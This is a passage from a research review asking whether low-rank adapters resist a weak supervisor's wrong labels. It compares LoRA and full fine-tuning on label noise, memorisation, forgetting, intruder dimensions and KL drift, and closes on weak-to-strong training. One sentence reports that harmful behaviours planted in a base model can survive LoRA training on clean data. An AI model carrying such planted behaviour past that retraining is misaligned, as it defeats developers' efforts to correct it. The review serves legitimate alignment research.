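Kim and colleagues attribute the adapters' robustness to limited capacity, but the rank-4 adapter could probably have stored all the wrong labels. SST-5 has 8,544 training sentences. With 60% symmetric noise, recording which labels are wrong, and what each wrong label is, takes about 18,500 bits. The adapter's 147,000 parameters could hold 78,000 bits at Tan and colleagues' low figure of 0.53 bits per parameter, and 295,000 at 2 bits per parameter.

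A more likely explanation is that training was too short. By Song and Ye's formula for small models, memorising labels that fill that share of the adapter's capacity would take about 24 epochs on the higher capacity estimate and about 170 on the lower one. The formula is only a rough guide for adapters, but both figures exceed the 20 epochs of training.

On two other datasets, LoRA began to lose accuracy within 20 epochs. On TREC, a set of questions labelled by the kind of answer they ask for, with 60% symmetric noise, LoRA peaked at 89.4% and averaged 77.2% at the end, while full fine-tuning fell from 90.2% to 55.9%. On 20Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, LoRA fell from 61.2% to 51.5%. LoRA seems to decline in the same way as full fine-tuning but more slowly, though only longer runs could show whether it eventually falls as far.

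Full fine-tuning can get similar protection without an adapter. Kim and colleagues tried Co-teaching, in which two models train side by side and each selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to train on. On SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise, Co-teaching raised full fine-tuning's final average from 35.5% to 46.1%, the same as plain LoRA, and its peak of 50.1% was higher than LoRA's. Co-teaching had an advantage, however, because the researchers supplied it with the true noise rate.

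### The cost of learning less from correct labels

Kim and colleagues also found that the small updates fitted the correctly labelled examples less well when other labels were wrong. Loss on those examples stayed well above the loss the same methods reached on a clean dataset. The researchers conclude that wrong labels interfere with learning more when the update is small.

Some of that extra loss may be a good sign. If only 40% of the labels are right, a model that has memorised nothing should give the true label a probability of about 40%. Its loss on every correctly labelled example is then −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, even if it always ranks the true label first. Full fine-tuning can get a lower loss by memorising which examples have correct labels, but that doesn't help on new sentences.

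Test accuracy is a better measure of how much performance an adapter loses. The clearest case is BANKING77 with 40% asymmetric noise, where LoRA's peak test accuracy was 2.4 points below that of full fine-tuning. An adapter can therefore learn less of the task while also copying fewer errors.

Kim and colleagues developed Clean Routing (CleaR) to recover what the small updates miss. The method is meant to use the adapter only on correctly labelled examples. After a few ordinary epochs, it divides the training examples into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and estimates the probability that each label is correct. An example whose label has a 70% chance of being correct passes through the adapter in roughly 70% of the layers, chosen at random, and through the frozen model alone in the others. The training also penalises predictions that differ from the model's earlier ones. At test time,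 the adapter is active in every layer.

On BANKING77 with 40% asymmetric noise, CleaR raised LoRA's peak from 64.5% to 68.9% and its final average from 61.8% to 68.1%. Both results were higher than those of full fine-tuning. Most of the benefit seems to come from the routing. In a test with bottleneck modules on SST-5, the final average was 49.7% with the full method, 48.6% without the penalty and 41.1% without the routing.

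CleaR relies on wrong labels having a higher loss early in training. If a student quickly learns a supervisor's rule, the wrong labels that rule produces will have a low loss, and CleaR will treat them as correct.

### Short training runs give adapters no advantage

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* They randomly flipped labels in six yes-or-no language tasks and trained BERT-large, which is about three times the size of BERT-base. Rank-8 adapters lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as more labels were flipped. Lower-rank adapters also lost more accuracy than higher-rank ones. On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, accuracy dropped sharply below rank 16.

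The length of training may explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps with eight examples per step, so a model saw at most 80,000 examples. The gap was especially clear on QNLI and QQP, which have about 105,000 and 364,000 training examples. If the runs used the full datasets, no model completed a pass through either one. In that case, full fine-tuning had little opportunity to memorise individual labels, so the adapter's slower learning was only a disadvantage.

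*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also reports no advantage for adapters after a short training run. It tests the effects of wrong labels, typing errors and grammatical errors on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The main experiments fully fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and trained adapters on Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. Typing and grammatical errors usually did little harm, but wrong labels did far more, including to the models with adapters. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, and Llama-2's fell from 94.1% to 85.1%.

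Only GPT-2 allows a direct comparison of the two training methods. After three epochs on 10,000 reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it scored 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA.

A difference of 1.6 points means little because results can vary so much between runs. When the researchers repeated the Llama-2 experiment with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A single run of each method could easily make either one look more robust.

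### A large model can memorise through an adapter

Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, trained a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with rank-32 adapters. Their baseline, a single ordinary adapter with no protection against noise, did much worse on noisy labels, especially on SST-2.

| Dataset | Correct labels | 20% symmetric noise | 40% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 98.6% | 95.2% | 90.2% |
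| AG News | 96.2% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| 20Newsgroups | 88.1% | 83.9% | 72.8% |
| SST-5 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 49.6% |
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 86.4% | 64.6% |

On SST-2, which has two classes, a model that was right only as often as its training labels would score 60%. The adapter scored 64.6%, and it can't have lacked capacity, since it had 13.7 million parameters for 5,099 training reviews, or about 2,700 per label. A typical weak-to-strong experiment has a ratio much closer to this one than to that of a rank-4 adapter on BERT. Yuan and colleagues did not fully fine-tune Llama, so full fine-tuning might have done even worse, but using an adapter was clearly not enough to protect the model from wrong labels.

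The researchers also tracked an ordinary adapter as it trained on TREC with 20% of the labels wrong. It fitted the correct labels first, then gradually fitted the wrong ones, as Steele's account of training predicts.

Yuan and colleagues used this order of learning to build a detector from two adapters of the same rank. The penalty on changes to the "clean" adapter starts small and grows, so that adapter learns mostly early in training, while the penalty on the "noisy" adapter starts large and shrinks, so it learns mostly later. The detector accepts a label as correct if the clean adapter fits it better than the noisy one does. On SST-2 with 40% symmetric noise, the detector recovered 86.3% of the correctly labelled reviews, and 99.95% of the labels it accepted were correct. A new adapter trained using these results scored 95.8%.

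The timing of the updates matters more than the number of adapters. On TREC with 40% symmetric noise, one ordinary adapter scored 90.2%, and two adapters without the penalties scored 77.8%. Penalising only the noisy adapter raised the two-adapter score to 95.2%, and penalising both raised it to 97.6%.

The method also used GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI. GPT-4o's answers served as examples of correct labels for training the detector, and GPT-4o later relabelled the examples that the detector rejected. Without the detector's own training objective, which depends on the examples of correct labels, accuracy on TREC with 40% noise was 92.0%, only slightly higher than with a single adapter. In weak-to-strong training, developers have no reliable stronger model to provide such labels.

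Steele also trained adapters on images, with 30% symmetric label noise. Ordinary adapter training reached 95.1% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46.7% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The scores don't show whether the adapters memorised fewer wrong labels than full fine-tuning would have, because there was no full fine-tuning run for comparison. The low CIFAR-10 score suggests that the model had trouble learning the task.

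### Adapters copy less text word for word

Privacy researchers have made a related comparison by fine-tuning a model on documents and checking whether it later reproduces them. This tests memorisation, but not of wrong labels.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on scientific papers for ten epochs. They had each model generate 1,000 texts and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When each training document appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the texts from the smallest fully fine-tuned model paraphrased training documents. With rank-16 adapters, the rate stayed close to zero at every model size and level of repetition.

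Wang and Li report a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, for all methods. That may have been much too high for full fine-tuning, or too low for the adapters. The adapters' small capacity also seems unlikely to explain the result. When Wang and Li updated only the last two layers and the output layer, the model again copied almost nothing, although the last two layers alone have about 14 million weights in the smallest GPT-2.

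Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, using models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on medical questions mixed with real medical records, 30% of which were repeated ten times, and chose learning rates separately for each model. They then gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. LoRA consistently memorised less than full fine-tuning, in some cases by a factor of ten, with similar accuracy on medical questions. The benefit was smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B, so it depends on more than model size.

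On Llama 3.2 3B, the exact-match rate for the repeated records rose with rank, from 0% at rank 4 to 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64, 49% at rank 256 and 50% at rank 1,024. Bossy and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank rose, so larger training steps are a less likely explanation for the increase. The rate for records that appeared only once was below 1% at every rank.

When several participants trained on their own data and repeatedly averaged their models, memorisation rose with every round for both methods. In a few cases, LoRA memorised slightly more than the other method in the first or second round. A low rate after a fixed number of rounds could therefore simply mean that LoRA takes longer to memorise.

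But Bossy and colleagues also tracked Llama 3.2 3B through training on all the data together, and found that LoRA had memorised less than full fine-tuning whenever the two were about equally accurate on medical questions. This is the best evidence here that adapters do more than delay memorisation, because stopping full fine-tuning earlier wouldn't have given the same result.

Even if low-rank adapters memorise less of patients' records, they may not memorise fewer wrong labels. Memorising a patient's record does little to help a model answer exam questions, so an adapter can learn to answer the questions without memorising the records. But a wrong label is an answer to the same kind of question the model is learning to answer, and training rewards the model for reproducing it.

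### A weak supervisor's mistakes are less random

Most of these experiments mislabel examples at random, whereas a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question. Even asymmetric noise, which fixes the wrong class in advance, is applied to randomly chosen examples.

The loss of accuracy depends on which examples are mislabelled. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 40% of the labels at random left GPT-2 with 82.3% accuracy. Flipping the same number on examples with a large influence on training left it with 75.5%.

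Kim and colleagues also tested noise that depends on the text. They trained a classifier on the correct labels, found sentences where it was unsure between two grades, and changed many of those labels to its second choice. With 40% of the SST-5 labels wrong, LoRA's final average was 3.0 points above full fine-tuning's. With 60% wrong, the gap was only 0.9 points, compared with 10.6 points for symmetric noise at the same rate, and LoRA's peak was slightly lower than full fine-tuning's. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that adapters may help much less when errors depend on the input.

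Yuan and colleagues came closer to weak supervision by using another model's mistakes. They trained an LSTM, an older and weaker type of language network, and replaced correct labels with its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary adapter scored 63.2% when 40% of the SST-2 labels were wrong. If one treats the labels' 60% accuracy as the supervisor's accuracy and the 97.0% from correct labels as the ceiling, the PGR is about 0.09. The LSTM must have been a very poor supervisor, because it had to be wrong on at least 40% of the reviews to supply that many mistakes, and guessing would be wrong on 50%. Its errors may have been nearly random, which would explain why the score is close to the 64.6% for symmetric noise.

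They also used datasets whose errors arose naturally, including similar sets of texts in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages. About half the Hausa labels and a third of the Yorùbá labels are wrong. Ordinary adapters scored 49.8% on Hausa and 67.0% on Yorùbá, and CleaR raised these scores to only 51.7% and 70.1%. The results don't include full fine-tuning on the same labels, so they can't show whether adapters offer any protection against naturally occurring errors.

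## Do low-rank updates learn less and forget less, and does that make them an anchor?

Low-rank adapters often learn less than full fine-tuning and forget less of what the base model could do. In the best-known comparison, adapters kept far more general ability than full fine-tuning when the model was learning to program, but hardly any more when it was learning mathematics. In some 2026 experiments, adapters forgot more than full fine-tuning. Even an adapter that forgets little may be a poor anchor against a supervisor's mistakes, because forgetting tests measure skills outside the trained task, while resisting a wrong label requires the student to keep a correct answer that training is pushing it to change.

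### Code and mathematics gave different results

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used about 110,000 question-answer pairs for programming and 395,000 for mathematics. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

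"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning as the share of problems solved on HumanEval (164 short programming tasks) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Random guessing would average about 0.33, and the most lightly trained adapters averaged about 0.65.

| Training | Method | Amount of training | Task score | General ability |
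|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instructions | Rank 16 | 4 epochs | 0.358 | 0.652 |
| Code, instructions | Rank 64 | 4 epochs | 0.417 | 0.632 |
| Code, instructions | Rank 256 | 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Code, instructions | Full fine-tuning | 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mathematics, instructions | Rank 256 | 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, instructions | Full fine-tuning | 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
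| Code, raw text | Rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Code, raw text | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Code, raw text | Full fine-tuning | 20 billion tokens | 0.263 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics, raw text | Rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 0.202 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, raw text | Full fine-tuning | 20 billion tokens | 0.293 | 0.618 |

The adapter's clearest success was in code instruction tuning, where at rank 256 it learned as much as full fine-tuning and kept much more general ability (0.631 against 0.446). Lower ranks learned less. General ability fell with longer training for every method, and after 16 epochs it was 0.509 at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.

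In mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 0.567 on general ability against 0.559 after 16 epochs of instruction tuning. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, since after two epochs it solved more problems than the adapter did after four, with the same general ability. On raw mathematical text, full fine-tuning learned far more without forgetting more.

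Biderman and colleagues also tested weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways to keep full fine-tuning from overfitting. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, and attention dropout randomly switches off some of the model's attention during training. When trained on the code instructions, models using either method learned and forgot about as much as they did with plain full fine-tuning, so the rank-256 adapter did better than either. But the study tried only two strengths of each method, and neither method pulls the model towards its pretrained weights. Comparing the adapter with a penalty on distance from the base model would have been a harder test.

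LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. When each model wrote 50 solutions to every HumanEval problem, the base model produced the most distinct programs, full fine-tuning produced the fewest, and LoRA fell in between. The measure is crude because two programs that differ only in spacing count as distinct. The extra variety didn't help the adapter solve more problems. Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA at rank 256 when each model had fewer than 64 attempts per problem, and the two were equal with 64 or more.

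### A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting

Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. Full fine-tuning can also change the model less by taking smaller steps, so an adapter is useful as an anchor only if it forgets less than full fine-tuning does for the same amount of learning.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning by training GPT-2-small on mathematics, code and general instructions. They tried a range of learning rates and saved models at several points in each run. For every adapter they saved, they found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher-rank adapters generally had better trade-offs than lower-rank ones, the opposite of what one would expect if a low rank were a good anchor. The result depends on using the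 same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for full fine-tuning as for pretraining.

They got the same result with Llama-2-7B on the mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues had used. When they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned best, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

This weakens the case for adapters, but it doesn't settle the result on code. The 7-billion-parameter test covered only mathematics, where full fine-tuning had already come out ahead. In the sweep by Biderman and colleagues, full fine-tuning learned code best at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and mathematics best at 1 × 10⁻⁵. The higher rate may partly explain why it forgot so much more on code. Two other rates came within 10% of its best code score, so a run at a lower rate might have kept more general ability while learning code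 nearly as well.

Other 2026 results also vary. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5 on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated tests by 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training data. LoRA learned less and forgot more, lowering those scores by 6.0 points in one comparison. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that after nine epochs a rank-8 adapter did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on two programming tests.

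LoRA looks better when compared with other parameter-efficient methods. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, which used a small adapter on a Qwen model, LoRA used an unusually high learning rate and forgot the most.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a change in the weights that helps to explain when adapters forget. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the existing strong directions, while LoRA often adds strong new directions that resemble none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions.

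Formally, a direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every direction xᵢ of the pretrained matrix is below a chosen threshold ε:

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the ten strongest directions in each matrix of the models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. They found intruder dimensions with adapters of rank 256 and below, but almost none with full fine-tuning. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. This is probably because a small adapter has to concentrate its whole change in a few directions, while full fine-tuning can spread its change over thousands.

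To test whether intruder dimensions are linked to forgetting, they trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with rank-8 adapters at several learning rates. The more intruder dimensions a model had, the worse it predicted text like that in its pretraining data, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the trained task. At high learning rates, the models trained with adapters had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models did.

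They then altered the trained models directly. In a Llama-2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, and that the trained task doesn't need them at full strength.

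The same researchers also report some of the best evidence for adapters. On six classification tasks at ordinary settings, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy, and LoRA forgot less. So forgetting less doesn't always result from learning less, though unlike Liu and colleagues, they didn't vary the learning rate of full fine-tuning in this comparison.

LoRA lost its advantage when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. Adapters of every rank forgot the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions. Developers who train a student on successive batches of weak labels and merge the adapter after each one could have the same problem.

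*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT-base lost an average of 19.9 points of accuracy on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning, but only 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%. The reported losses cover three earlier tasks. If there were four tasks in total, adding the losses back puts average accuracy just after learning each task at about 79% for full fine-tuning and about 60% for LoRA. So the main reason LoRA forgot little seems to be that it hadn't learned much in the first place.

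### How many directions does a task need?

Biderman and colleagues also measured how many directions full fine-tuning uses. They subtracted the original weights from the weights after training on Python code, and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the change. The count was 10 to 100 times a typical adapter rank, even at the first checkpoint, and grew with training.

Learning to program may not require so many directions. Adding a little random noise to a weight matrix has a similar effect on its spectrum of singular values, and many of the directions may therefore do nothing useful. Biderman and colleagues note that a low-rank solution may exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

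Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that some skills need a high-rank change. They trained Qwen models on example conversations to follow multi-step procedures, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. A correct conversation has to take the right branch at each decision and reach the right end point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in 200 conversations per model and scored each one from 1 to 5.

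| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

These scores measure task success. The travel adapters reached some end point in at least 95% of conversations, but often by skipping decisions or missing information. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also scored full fine-tuning higher in every comparison, but by smaller margins. For travel booking, it gave 3.64 at rank 32 and 4.32 with full fine-tuning.

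Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to rank. The best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the change that full fine-tuning made, measured by the sum of squared weight changes. They conclude that no other learning rate or optimizer could close the gap. But an adapter can succeed without reproducing that change, as long as it finds some change that makes the model follow the procedure.

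The set-up may also have contributed to the gap. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for the adapters. They describe choosing the full fine-tuning checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out conversations, but don't describe doing the same for the travel adapters. Those adapters trained for 20 epochs, although the rank-32 adapter had its lowest held-out loss after three. If they scored the adapters at the end of training, overfitting could account for some of the gap, and for the lower scores at higher ranks.

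Dennis and colleagues found that the rank-32 adapter, at its best epoch, predicted the words of held-out conversations better than full fine-tuning did, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. They think the adapter learned the surface patterns of the conversations but missed the procedure behind them. If adapters tend to do this, a student trained with one could pick up a weak supervisor's habits of expression more easily than the skill the labels were meant to teach.

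The gap is much smaller in classification. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million parameters to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. They used 29,095 labelled prompts, rank-16 adapters and 15 random seeds for each method. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than the adapters when the models trained on the labels alone.

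They then tried six learning rates for each method on one of the models. Both methods learned best at a quarter of the conventional rate, and the conventional rate had hurt LoRA far more than full fine-tuning. At the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a tie by the standard the researchers had set in advance. This suggests that a rank-16 adapter may learn everything that full fine-tuning does on a task like judging answers. If so, any protection it offers would have to come from something other than learning less.

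The adapters didn't generalise more cautiously either. Alderete and colleagues tested the models on harmless prompts that look harmful. At the conventional learning rates, adapters wrongly flagged more of these prompts than full fine-tuning did in three of four comparisons, for example 37.9% against 27.1%. The adapters may have relied more on superficial signs of danger, though a badly chosen learning rate could also explain the result.

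### Does an adapter keep the model's outputs close to the base model's?

An anchor has to limit changes in what the model outputs. The usual measure of such changes is the KL divergence. For each token, it compares the trained model's probabilities p with the base model's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over every possible next token y. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and large when the trained model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

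In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that a second model, trained on human preferences, scores highly. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model from drifting into odd answers that score well only because of the scorer's mistakes. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested whether an adapter makes the penalty unnecessary. They trained LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, then had other language models compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

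The adapter's answers won 47.5% of comparisons with the penalty and 48.2% without it. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself restrains the model because it leaves most of the weights frozen. They acknowledge that testing this explanation requires a comparison with full fine-tuning without the penalty, which they lacked the computing power to run. Full fine-tuning might have done just as well without the penalty over such a short run.

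Their measurements also show that the adapter didn't keep the outputs close to the reference model's. KL divergence rose throughout training, and without the penalty it reached about six times its level with the standard penalty. Win rates eventually fell as the divergence grew. When the researchers rewarded divergence, the same small adapter moved the model well beyond the range in which its answers were best. An adapter may slow the drift, but it doesn't usefully limit how far the model can move.

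Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They generated responses with fine-tuned Llama-2 models, then checked how likely the base model was to choose each token. Models with rank-8 adapters mostly chose tokens that the base model would also have chosen, and their token probabilities changed most in the first 5% of each sentence. Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities more, and more evenly.

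Ghosh and colleagues also traced some factual errors to the training data. When a fine-tuned model made something up, it had often borrowed words from a training example on a similar subject, and full fine-tuning did this more than LoRA. That looks like the protection the hypothesis predicts, but they used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for both methods. That rate is low for an adapter, so the LoRA models may have stayed close to the base model because they had barely trained.

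A student can copy a mistake even when its average shift from the base model is small. Suppose the base model gives the correct verdict on an answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Training moves these to 0.49 and 0.51, so the student now gives the wrong verdict. The KL divergence on that token is about 0.53, but if the verdict is part of a 100-token response that hasn't otherwise changed, the average is only 0.005 per token. Sun and colleagues found the best answers at averages of 0.05 to 0.12, so a student could reverse its verdict and still look very close to the base model. The beginning of a response, where Ghosh and colleagues saw adapters change the most, is also where a one-word verdict would appear.

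### Keeping other skills is different from resisting wrong labels

In the earlier example, the weak supervisor judges 10,000 answers and gets 3,000 wrong. Suppose the strong model, before training, would judge 8,500 of the 10,000 correctly, including 2,400 that the supervisor got wrong. Training on the supervisor's labels pushes the model toward the wrong judgment on each of those 2,400 answers. The hypothesis is about how many of them it will still judge correctly afterwards, and how well it will judge new answers of the same kind.

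The forgetting studies don't measure whether low-rank updates preserve a model's correct answers when the training labels contradict them. Biderman and colleagues trained on code and tested common sense, and no training example contradicted the model's common-sense answers. A model may keep such skills because the training data doesn't conflict with them.

An adapter's structure suggests how a student could keep its other skills and still copy every mistake its supervisor makes. The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output, so it has no effect when Ax is zero. With rank 8 and inputs of 4,096 numbers, that is true along at least 4,088 independent directions. If text on other subjects lies mostly along those directions, the model will keep its other skills. Prompts that ask for a judgement may all share a feature that lies along the remaining eight directions, and the adapter could then change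 those judgements completely. In practice, inputs for different tasks overlap more than this, but low rank does not limit how much the adapter can change the trained skill.

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, trained Qwen3-8B with rank-32 adapters to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 types, using labels from the larger Qwen3-32B. Training on the labels alone improved classification and left scores on general knowledge, science and instruction-following close to the base model's. However, they selected runs that beat the base model on every test, which favoured good retention, and they did no full fine-tuning for comparison. The usual tests of general ability also reveal little about learned errors, since a student could copy the larger model's labelling mistakes and still do well on all three.

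*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) comes closer to the right measure because it counts gains and losses within the same set of questions. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to add knowledge, then counted the questions the model had learned to answer and those it could no longer answer.

| Questions | LoRA learned | LoRA forgot | Full fine-tuning learned | Full fine-tuning forgot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
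| MMLU, general knowledge | 168 | 176 | 168 | 188 |
| MedQA, medical exams | 193 | 286 | 191 | 264 |
| ARC-C, school science | 104 | 79 | 104 | 88 |
| CSQA, common sense | 86 | 164 | 86 | 163 |

The two methods learned almost exactly the same number of answers, so the adapter wasn't simply undertrained. It forgot slightly fewer answers on two sets and slightly more on the other two. The model wasn't given wrong labels, so this doesn't directly test the hypothesis. But the adapter did not consistently protect correct answers close to the material it was learning.

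The experiments on mislabelled data more directly suggest that any protection is limited. Llama-3.1-8B could almost certainly tell positive film reviews from negative ones before fine-tuning, but it lost most of that ability when Yuan and colleagues trained it through an adapter on data with 40% of the labels wrong.

A proper test would record the strong model's answers before fine-tuning. After training, researchers would take new questions that the model had originally answered correctly and the supervisor gets wrong, and count how many the model still answers correctly. They would also need to compare adapters and full fine-tuning when both had learned the same amount from the supervisor's *correct* labels. Otherwise, the method that had learned less would look like the better anchor.

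An anchor would also block some useful corrections. In the example, the strong model starts out wrong on 1,500 answers, and the supervisor is right about 900 of those. A student that never changed its original answers would resist all 2,400 harmful corrections but miss all 900 useful ones. Other anchors, such as an explicit KL penalty or averaging the trained weights with the original ones, involve the same trade-off. An anchor can also preserve faults that are worse than ordinary mistakes. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that harmful behaviours planted in a base model often survive LoRA training on clean data when full fine-tuning would partly remove them. They attribute this mainly to weak, poorly aimed updates rather than to low rank.

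## What happened when low-rank adapters were tried in weak-to-strong training?

A search of the literature found only one direct test of whether low-rank adapters reduce the learning of a weak supervisor's errors, and it showed no benefit. The 2023 test is reported in two sentences of an appendix, with no figures. Several later studies train their students with adapters but have no fully fine-tuned students for comparison. The closest recent experiment that compares the two methods is about a different problem, the transfer of a teacher's hidden preferences. In that experiment, students trained with low-rank adapters picked up far more of the preferences than fully fine-tuned students did.

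### Students overfit to their supervisors

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, students reached a PGR above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often passed 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the weakest supervisors to above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. PGR was lowest, usually about 0.1, in reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

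When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell, so some of the missing performance had been reached earlier in training. In reward modelling, the fall began well before the end of the first epoch. A student sees each example only once in an epoch, so memorising particular labels is an unlikely cause. The student more probably learned regularities in the supervisor's mistakes that also hold for new questions.

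To measure how much the student lost by training to the end, the researchers found the point in each run where it did best on the true labels. On the language tasks, PGR was about 15 percentage points higher at that point than at the end of training. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling model 90%, that difference is 3 points of accuracy. Stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. For reward modelling, PGR was about 5 points higher at the best stopping point than at the end of training. All these figures may be slightly too high, because choosing the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones.

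On the language tasks, an adapter that only prevented the late decline could therefore raise PGR by about 10 points over early stopping on weak labels. It could raise PGR further if it also kept the student from copying mistakes before its performance peaks.

### Counting shared errors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. The students they trained in the ordinary way often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

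On yes-or-no tasks, agreement can supply what PGR leaves out, the split between errors the student shares with its supervisor and errors of its own. If both models are wrong, they have given the same answer, and it follows that

shared errors = (agreement − student accuracy + supervisor error rate) / 2

A supervisor might be right on 70% of questions and its student on 80%. If they agree on 84%, they are both wrong on (0.84 − 0.80 + 0.30) / 2, or 17%, of all questions, and the student alone is wrong on another 3%. If they agree on only 70%, both are wrong on 10% and the student alone is wrong on another 10%. PGR is the same for both students, so it would not show whether an adapter had turned the first into the second.

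A student may share an error with its supervisor without having copied it, because some questions are hard or misleading enough that a student trained on true labels would also get them wrong. The overlap between the ceiling model's errors and the supervisor's gives a baseline for how often this happens.

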